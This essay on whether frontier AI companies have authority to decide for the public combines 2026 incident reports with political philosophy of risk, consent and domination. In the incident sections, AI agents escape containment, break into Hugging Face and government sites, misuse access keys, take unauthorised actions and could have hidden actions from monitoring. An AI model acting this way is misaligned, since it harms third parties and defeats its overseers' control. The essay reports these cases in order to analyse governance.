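# Who should decide about frontier AI: private companies, public authority and the dissolution of corporations

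## Which decisions a few AI companies make, and who can overrule them

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains them. In late 2026, three American companies lead: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Other American companies, such as Amazon, and Chinese ones, such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, trail them by some months. The list is short mainly because few organisations can pay for the computers and specialists needed to train these models.

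The people who run these companies make decisions that affect people well beyond their customers. Others dispute whether they have any right to do so, and what the remedy should be if they don't. Some people would let the companies decide within ordinary law. Others want a public body to license frontier training, or want the public to own the technology. The most drastic remedy under discussion is involuntary dissolution, in which a court or government ends a company's legal existence against its owners' will.

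### What the companies decide

OpenAI and Anthropic needed no one's permission to speed up or slow down training, and in the summer of 2026 they made different choices. On August 18 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,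 pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the rivals might be hard to persuade.

A developer also decides how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release. Under the framework, OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. A committee of company leaders makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject.

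Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. The owners of those systems had no part in the decision, though it may well have been reasonable, since the same skill helps people who defend computer systems. Caution is also expensive for the developer. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

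AI companies also decide whether to release a finished model or keep it inside the company. On September 28 OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions.

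In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. The sources are numerous but anonymous, and neither company's published reply denies that the debate is happening. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

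Anthropic's point matters because an unreleased model can affect people other than its maker. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the most serious incidents of the year. A developer that keeps its best model to itself also keeps the advantages of using it, which raises the question of who gets access. In August, according to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some new models to selected partners before anyone else. Sometimes companies limit access for practical reasons. In September OpenAI closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to new customers because demand for Astra was straining its computers, Siddiqui reported. Some developers, including several of the Chinese ones, instead publish their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

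The company that trains a model likewise decides what values it follows. OpenAI sets out its choices in a public document called the Model Spec, which it rewrote on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models must exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is based on five values, under which a model should follow what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, software developers who build on the model direct it within those boundaries, and ordinary users direct it within what remains. Few people would object to the five values in the abstract, but they will disagree about what counts as harm or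 care in a particular case. By training the model, OpenAI settles that question for everyone who uses it. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had rejected AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". Publishing the Spec usefully lets outsiders criticise it, but OpenAI still decides what it says.

Finally, a developer decides when to pause training and when to resume it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, announced the halt on September 25, and resumed training on October 1. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional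 safeguards", as quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

OpenAI set teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to break out of their confinement, and it repaired the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on, but they had not checked the repairs.

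### Incidents that reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data that other people share. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* in October that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could attack computer systems. It said the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activity. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

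On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US federal government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, they found and used access keys meant for software developers, though they collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, they took public information and posted it elsewhere online. Condon reports a more serious allegation from the AI evaluator Transluce, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this allegation.

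Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models being tested at an outside partner had escaped onto the open internet and reached real servers. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

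The reported damage in the government cases was slight. Anthropic's cases are troubling because the two affected companies did not know that anything had happened, so they could not have complained, sued or asked a regulator for help. They found out because Anthropic looked and then chose to tell them.

### What a corporation is

The companies that made these choices are corporations, and the legal remedies against them depend on that status. A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist when its founders leave or die. It is created by a corporate charter, a document that its organisers file with a government or that a government grants. In the United States, that government is nearly always a state, which requires little more than correct papers and a fee. Anthropic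 and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

Incorporation gives shareholders a large privilege called limited liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors generally cannot take their houses and savings. If a company with $10 billion in assets causes $50 billion of harm, victims who win every case and take everything the company owns still bear $40 billion of the loss, unless insurance covers some of it. This hardly matters for most businesses, because the harm they could do is smaller than what they own, but it matters more for an AI developer whose own executives talk about catastrophe.

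Dissolution ends a corporation's existence as a legal person. Owners usually choose it when a business has failed or run its course. It is involuntary when a court or government orders it against their wishes. Either way, winding up follows, in which someone pays the company's debts and sells or distributes what remains. An AI company's computers and model weights pass to somebody else unless an order provides otherwise.

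### Power, authority, legitimacy and accountability

On October 1 OpenAI had the power to restart its training runs. It had the computers and the staff, and nobody stopped it. Authority, by contrast, is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger other people. A company can have the power without the right, as a driver has the power to speed through a village. Legal permission does not fully settle whether a company has the right, because there are many things the law does not address. People disagree about whether the absence of a law gives a company the right to put strangers at risk or only means that no legislature has yet dealt with the question.

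Power is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept how it is held and used, whether or not they are content with it. That reason can be a fair election, consent, or a record of competent and honest decisions. Defenders of the companies tend to appeal to competence, while critics point to the absence of consent, so they can agree on every fact about a decision to pause development or release a model and still disagree about whether it was legitimate.

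A decision-maker is accountable if someone can demand reasons and impose consequences. Developers have become fairly open about their reasons. OpenAI publishes incident reports, and in November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described letting four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors can find faults and make them public, which gives them some influence, but their power to inspect doesn't let them forbid anything. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI itself went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

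### Who can overrule a developer today

Employees can argue, resign or go to the press, but they have no veto. The following have at least some power to reverse a developer's decision or make it pay for one:

- The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive or reject a plan. At OpenAI a board committee on safety and security oversees management's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. How independent such boards are in practice is disputed.
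- Investors can vote out directors where their shares carry that right, and can refuse to put in more money. Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2026, now answers to public shareholders as well. Their interest is mainly financial and may favour speed.
- Courts can award damages, forbid a particular act and, in some circumstances, dissolve a company. They have to wait until someone with the legal right to sue brings a case, which usually means after the harm.
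- Regulators have a foothold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, sets out how the company means to meet its duties under a California statute and the European Union's AI Act, and the US government intervened in some releases during the year. On the pace of development, though, President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.
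- Customers can take their business elsewhere, which gives them some influence over the products on sale. They have little over a model that the company never sells, and Hugging Face's systems were not broken into because it had bought the wrong subscription.

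## The argument that companies have no authority to decide for everyone

Many critics of the AI companies object to more than their safety record. They think that a company which puts the whole world at risk is making a decision that was never its to make, even if it decides carefully and turns out to be right. Different writers put this differently, but the case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

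1. By training and releasing frontier models, AI companies expose everyone to serious and perhaps irreversible harm.
2. Most of the people they expose have not consented and cannot opt out.
3. Nobody has the right to make a decision of that kind without authorisation from the public.
4. The companies have no such authorisation.
5. Therefore the companies have no authority to make these decisions.

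The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Someone could accept it and still think that the models should be built, or that a particular release was wise, because the conclusion is only about whether companies have the authority to decide for everyone.

The break-in at Hugging Face did only modest harm to an outsider, and the first premise requires the possibility of something much worse. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the harm could be irreversible, because people who lose control of a more intelligent system might never regain it, whereas climate change allows some trial and error. O'Sullivan (2025), a critic of the companies, disagrees. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan contends that talk of catastrophe helps company leaders pose as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from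 people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. If O'Sullivan is right, the first premise covers only present harms, and the case for public authorisation begins to resemble the case for ordinary regulation. The companies can't easily use this objection, though, because several of their leaders have publicly put the chance of catastrophe well above zero.

The second premise is easier to defend. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates the risks that individuals mostly choose, such as eating saturated fat, from societal risks that others tend to impose on them, such as a liquefied gas plant. Frontier AI is closer to the gas plant, because people who stop using ChatGPT are still exposed to risks from the model. The third and fourth premises remain, and most of the philosophy below is about the third.

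### Who makes the case

Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas wrote *We need to democratize AI* just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The board ran a non-profit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, so it had as strong a claim as any private body to act for everyone. Landemore and Tasioulas object that four people made the decision and explained it only in the vaguest terms, though they take no side on whether the dismissal was right. They think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked the authority to issue binding orders. At a minimum, they argue, people who make decisions like this owe reasons to the staff and the public.

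Two of those four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that the same events had led them to think an AI company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure to make profits. They had sat at the top of an unusual structure designed to restrain OpenAI, and they concluded that the structure had failed. Their argument is about whether self-governance works, so it would matter even to someone who did not care about consent.

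In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres calls it "a form of tyranny" to build superintelligence without the consent of the people it may kill. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, and nobody would ask whether the executive was a thoughtful person. The comparison is useful because it sets aside the novelty of AI, though the fertiliser company offers no benefit on the scale that AI companies promise.

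The journalist Garrison Lovely distinguishes between asking the public how to build AI and asking whether to build it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his essays had constantly called for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) answers that any such process would begin with the decision to build the technology, which Amodei had already made for everyone else. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided whether to use what they said. Amodei told CBS in September that he was open to some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, and that this would be "the work of years". He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the public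 would get its say after the decision whether to build it had been made.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, reached a similar view from a dispute over research. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training rival models, and it backed down after criticism. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objected to Anthropic making the decision at all, whatever its quality: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." His remedy is a well-funded research commons in which many more people could work at the frontier. That fits badly with the third premise, because if training a frontier model puts strangers at risk, a commons increases the number of people who impose that risk without asking those strangers.

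Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the argument on September 3, 2026, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In a statement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders objected to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and said, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." Including "people throughout the world" creates a difficulty for any national legislature, as the last objection below explains.

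### Imposing risk without consent

McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* begins with two claims that most people accept: some risks may be imposed on another person only with their consent, and others may be imposed without it. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say which risks require consent.

Suppose everyone has a right not to be killed by others. Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating a right would also violate it. The answer can't be "any chance at all", as Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, because driving through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, so nobody could ever drive. A cutoff of, say, one in a million could permit driving, but Nozick noticed that the rights tradition has no such cutoff for harms. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it would be odd for the same tradition to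 ignore small probabilities. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical problems with both a cutoff and an alternative in which people may infringe the right but then owe compensation.

Adding up harms and benefits avoids this puzzle but has other problems. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, compared with 10 from venting. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. The totals also don't show how the harms and benefits are distributed. A factory in Sweden can pass the test because the country as a whole gains, even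 if people living nearby bear the entire health risk and receive little of the money.

The usual defence of relying on averages is that they come true over many cases. If a seat belt law is expected to cut yearly road deaths from 400 to 300, about 100 people a year will live because of it. Hansson points out that this defence fails for an event such as a nuclear war, because no number of other decisions could balance it out. The same problem applies to a training run with a small chance of global catastrophe.

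Hansson himself proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think this leaves something out. Their main example is an earlier kind of AI, the self-driving cars that Google was testing on the streets of Chandler, Arizona. In December 2018 residents were slashing the cars' tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and the wife of the boy's father said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The tests were legal. Companies had moved them to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

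Maheshwari and Nyholm consider several explanations of how the residents were wronged even though the car missed, including that they had fewer safe options and had lost control over their own exposure to risk. They accept much of this but think it overlooks the company's power over the residents. The company could decide, as it pleased and with little consequence for itself, how safe other people's streets would be. Maheshwari and Nyholm would therefore add to Hansson's test the condition that the risk must not involve domination.

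### Domination and private government

The idea of domination comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave still isn't free, because he acts only with the master's permission. In 1996 Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this definition to technology companies. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit says that freedom requires that doors be open and that no doorkeeper stand ready to close them.

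For AI, this means that a good safety record does not give a company the authority to decide for everyone. A company that never has an accident still resembles the kind master, because people's safety depends on its choosing to be careful.

It is less clear that exposing someone to a risk interferes with their choices. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts replacing one of a person's options with a worse one as interference, typically by making some harm more likely. Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this to Chandler, where a safe walk in the neighbourhood became riskier. A frontier model might likewise add a small chance of disaster to everything anyone does. That stretches the idea considerably, because Pettit usually has particular choices in mind, such as those of an employee whose boss could fire him for speaking about politics. Pettit also requires the dominating party to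 know of its power. A company that has written down its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe meets this condition more clearly than one that never investigated the risk, which awkwardly favours companies that don't investigate.

Pettit thinks people need only enough security in their basic liberties to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, not perfect safety. Social norms can provide some of that security. On this account, a company under effective outside checks might impose some risk on strangers without dominating them.

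Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious complaint is subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, a person can be subordinate only to another individual human being, and only if the two have a real relationship and in some way register the difference in power, so someone who has never heard of OpenAI cannot be subordinate to it. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but anyone who finds his account more convincing should rest the argument mainly on the risk and the lack of consent.

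Elizabeth Anderson brought republican thinking to business in two 2015 lectures, *When the Market Was "Left"* and *Private Government*. In the second, she observes that government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions. It is private government if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Anderson argues that most American workplaces fit this description, because managers give orders, can often dismiss people for what they say off duty, and do not answer to anyone below them.

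An AI company's staff may well live under private government in this sense, but the general public does not, because OpenAI does not give them orders and cannot fire them. Anderson's account of the word "private" applies better to the public. Calling something private from a person means telling them that it is none of their business. They may have no right to know about it, no claim to have their interests counted, or no right to hold anyone to account. A company that treats a training run as its private affair is telling the rest of the world something like this. The claim is plausible when only owners, staff and customers stand to lose, but it is hard to defend once the company itself says that the run could kill other people.

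### Who may govern through technology

Seth Lazar starts from the power that companies already exercise through software. People can disobey a law, but a platform's designer can remove the option to disobey. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there needs a duty to obey the law, but it still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that the question of authority arises wherever someone governs, which means settling and enforcing the basic norms of a community, whether or not by law.

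Lazar then asks what the holders of such power do with it, how they exercise it, and who they are. Good answers to the first two questions don't settle the third. Facebook, for example, created an Oversight Board whose decisions often seem reasonable and whose procedures seem impeccable. Lazar argues that the board still lacks authority to govern, because its only authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it. In Lazar's view, authority to govern has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

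When Lazar applied this test to AI companies, he found that they worked on how well their models behaved and settled questions of safety "unilaterally and intransparently". The charge of intransparency is weaker today, since OpenAI publishes incident reports and the Model Spec. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, considers the same defence on behalf of Anthropic, which publishes a constitution for Claude, and replies that the public did not authorise the document, however transparent or carefully considered it is. This supports the fourth premise. The ease of incorporation also supports it, since a state grants a charter without considering whether the new company should train a dangerous model. The premise now needs some qualification because some public rules apply to frontier developers, but no public body decided that the largest training runs of 2026 should go ahead.

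Companies may also gain the appearance of authority without anyone granting them any. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays by AI leaders, one of them Amodei's. Both leaders concede that the risks are real, but they treat each one as "a speed bump rather than a stop sign" and present their firms as indispensable to the future they describe. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

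Lazar's argument fits the choice of a model's values very well, because the company is setting rules for everyone who uses the model. It fits a dangerous training run less well, because the company sets no rules for people who never use the resulting model. Lazar also makes an exception for matters over which someone properly has sole authority, and a company might say that its own computers are such a matter. A defender of the argument has to use the first premise to answer that claim. Lazar thinks eliminating the mere possibility of domination is impossible and that trying would be undesirable, so he aims to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. His argument does not rely on Pettit, so a reader who rejects republicanism can still reach the third premise through equality and collective self-government.

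### A farmer and a training run

Suppose an American company is about to train a model, and its own staff think there is a 1% chance that this will cause a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's people. A maize farmer in Zambia then has a one in a thousand chance of dying because of the training run, the same as each neighbour in Hansson's gas leak. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed limits for a lethal risk are one in 100,000 and one in a million, so her risk is at least a hundred times higher than either limit. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million, although the actual number would be either zero or 800 million.

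The farmer has not consented. She does not use the company's products, so she never accepted any terms, and she cannot escape the risk by moving. She might agree if she understood what the company was offering, as it may claim, but it has not asked her or anyone who represents her.

The company's best reply is that she also stands to gain from the run, through benefits such as better seed, cheaper medicine and longer lives for her children. If the gains are large and actually reach her, the run may satisfy Hansson's criterion. But the company estimated both the gains and the risk, and it makes money if the gains seem to outweigh the risk. Even a correct estimate would not give it the right to act on her behalf, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation will help a competent patient still needs the patient's consent.

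Compensation is a weak justification for imposing this risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses everyday risks like driving, where philosophers often treat compensation as part of what justifies a useful but risky activity. After a disaster on this scale, though, the farmer may be dead, and the company would have far too little money to pay the survivors. Paying everyone alive even $100 in advance would cost $800 billion, and if the farmer had no chance to refuse the money, taking it would not amount to consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm make the related point that a person can receive compensation and remain just as much under the other party's power.

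Finally, even if the run is legal, that gives the farmer little reason to accept the decision. Legality protects the company from punishment in its own country. The residents of Chandler could at least vote in Arizona, but the farmer cannot vote in any American election. And if the run is legal only because no law addresses it, no legislature has weighed her interests.

A licensed driver who passes through the farmer's village also puts her at risk without asking, so her complaint against the company cannot rest on a lack of individual consent alone. But Zambia's public authorities set the rules of the road, test drivers and can take a licence away, and she has a vote in that country. Roads also bring buyers to her maize, and she may drive on them herself, imposing the same sort of risk on others. The worst crash would kill a few dozen people, and the country could learn from it and change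 the rules. With the training run, no authority answerable to her made the rules, she cannot impose a similar risk in return, and there may be no chance to change the rules after a disaster.

### Objections

Every important invention affects people who never agreed to it. Railways and electricity, which Konwinski compares to AI, reordered whole societies, and their inventors did not seek a public vote first. The reply is that the argument concerns serious physical danger to everyone, which most inventions do not pose. A company that builds a recipe app needs no public mandate, even if it puts cookbook publishers out of business. But this reply requires a threshold of danger, and Nozick and Holm have shown how hard it is to derive one from rights alone. A defender can answer that the public should set the threshold, as it sets speed limits, without waiting for philosophers to find the one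 correct number. That seems partly right, but companies and critics will argue about which models exceed the threshold, and today's evidence about catastrophe is too limited to settle many of those arguments.

Another objection is that if everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, a single refusal could stop anything. This would defeat a version of the argument that required individual consent, and Torres and Lovely sometimes write as if they held that version. The third premise requires only public authorisation, which a majority can give through fair procedures, just as it authorises driving. The outvoted minority then bears a risk it opposed, but it had an equal say and can try to reverse the decision. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) doubts that this frees anyone from domination, because a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough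 to dominate any single person. Public authorisation may therefore move unchecked power from a company to a majority. Lazar's version withstands this objection better than Pettit's because it requires that people have a fair share in power, not that abuse of power be impossible.

The most damaging objection is that a national vote cannot authorise a risk to the whole world. If authority must come from the people subject to the power, Congress cannot consent for the Zambian farmer any more than OpenAI can. No existing body represents everyone, so the argument seems to rule out any frontier training that carries a global risk, whoever approves it. Some critics would accept that result. Others could say that authorisation comes in degrees, with approval by an elected legislature better than none and approval by many governments better still. Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to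 seek international agreements, and Amodei has suggested joint oversight by elected governments. Hamilton adds that multinational companies have a great deal of room to escape the control of any one state, which is a practical reason to look beyond the nation.

The objection is weaker against a national prohibition. A country that stops a dangerous training run on its own territory does not expose the farmer to the risk of that run. The ban may deprive her of a medicine that the model would have helped to discover, or leave the field to a less careful developer abroad, and either could harm her greatly. But people do not usually need a stranger's consent to refrain from endangering her, so a single legislature is in a better position to forbid a training run that endangers people worldwide than to approve one.

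## The argument that companies may decide within the law

Most defenders of the companies accept that a legislature may forbid a dangerous training run, but they deny that a company needs anyone's approval for a run that no law forbids. Some appeal to liberty and the benefits of innovation, and others argue that customers, investors and courts already hold companies to account. Developers often argue that they are in a race, and that if the careful companies stop, less careful ones or rival states will decide how AI is developed. These arguments do not depend on one another.

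### Liberty and innovation

In a free country, people may act without first justifying themselves to the government, which must justify any prohibition and set it out in a law that people can read in advance. On this view, people keep that liberty when they pool their money and form a corporation. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls the principle "permissionless innovation". In his 2014 book of that name, he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most other problems as they come up.

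One argument for letting companies decide within the law is that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. Nobody voted on the internet, and voters in 1990 could hardly have weighed up online banking or video calls. A permission system also tends to favour established firms, which can afford the paperwork and may help to write the rules. In November 2025, after Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

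Delaying a useful technology also harms people, though they are hard to identify. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that restricting AI before anyone has shown harm deprives people of its benefits. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, and a safety review delays it by six months. The delay leads to 50,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the review also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average, and the public would have been better off without it. But if the disaster would kill 800 million, as in the example of the Zambian farmer, the same reduction saves eight million lives on average, far more than are lost to the delay. The case against prior control is therefore strong for most software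 but weak for anything that could plausibly kill on that scale.

Thierer's principle contains an exception for serious harm, and critics think frontier models fall within it. Much of the dispute is therefore about who bears the burden of proof, and the evidence on catastrophe is thin enough that whichever side bears it will probably lose. Critics add that dealing with problems as they come up works only if society survives the first one. On the details, defenders reasonably reply that legislators are bad at defining which AI to restrict. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, complained in November 2026 that the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would criminalise AI that people already use.

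The liberty argument looks strongest when a company uses its freedom to refuse the government. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Hours later, an interviewer asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei why Americans should trust him rather than the federal government with such decisions. According to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he answered, "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want", and pointed out that the Pentagon could use another supplier. He also said that some of the surveillance he feared was legal, because the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the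 government buys.

A company that needed the government's permission to operate might not have dared to refuse. But a right to refuse a sale does not imply a right to train a dangerous model, because training one may put strangers in danger and refusing a sale does not. Amodei himself said that these decisions were Congress's job in the long run, and that Anthropic had to draw a line in the meantime because Congress moves slowly.

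### Accountability without elections

Most people accept that airline pilots and supermarket managers are unelected, because others can sack them, sue them or shop elsewhere. Defenders of the companies think that AI developers answer to more people, and more quickly, than most officials do. Voters who are disappointed in a government usually have to wait years to replace it, and there is some evidence that AI companies' customers act sooner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and attributes it partly to users who disliked several Claude Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

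Staff, investors and competitors also put pressure on companies. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his resignation letter described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and newspapers reported it. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), and fell below their initial price within a week. After objections from critics, including possible customers, Anthropic also dropped its policy of silently worsening answers for some users.

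But each of these groups disciplines a company over what the group itself cares about. The customers who left Claude wanted a better model, and few are likely to have left because of the risk to people who never use it. Investors may even discourage caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to Rogelberg, Amodei said on a podcast in February that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Sharma's resignation drew attention to the problem, but the company also lost an employee who was worried about it.

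People harmed by a company can sue it even if they are not its customers. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to take the right amount of care, and no official needs to approve its plans. That incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If safeguards costing $3 billion would remove the risk entirely, they would bring the world an expected net gain of $7 billion, but a company that considered only its own finances would not buy them. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem for moderate disasters, but after the very worst ones there may be no courts left to hear a claim.

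So markets and courts discipline developers well on product quality and fairly well on ordinary injuries, but least well on the risks that led critics to ask for public authorisation.

### What the executives say when people ask who elected them

On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" He replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg gives this wording, along with Amodei's remark that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, which Amodei gave as a reason he had always wanted regulation. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) revived the exchange on November 30, 2026, which may have led some readers to think Amodei had just said it.

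Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he was open to joint governance by several elected governments, but he did not want one government in charge because it could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

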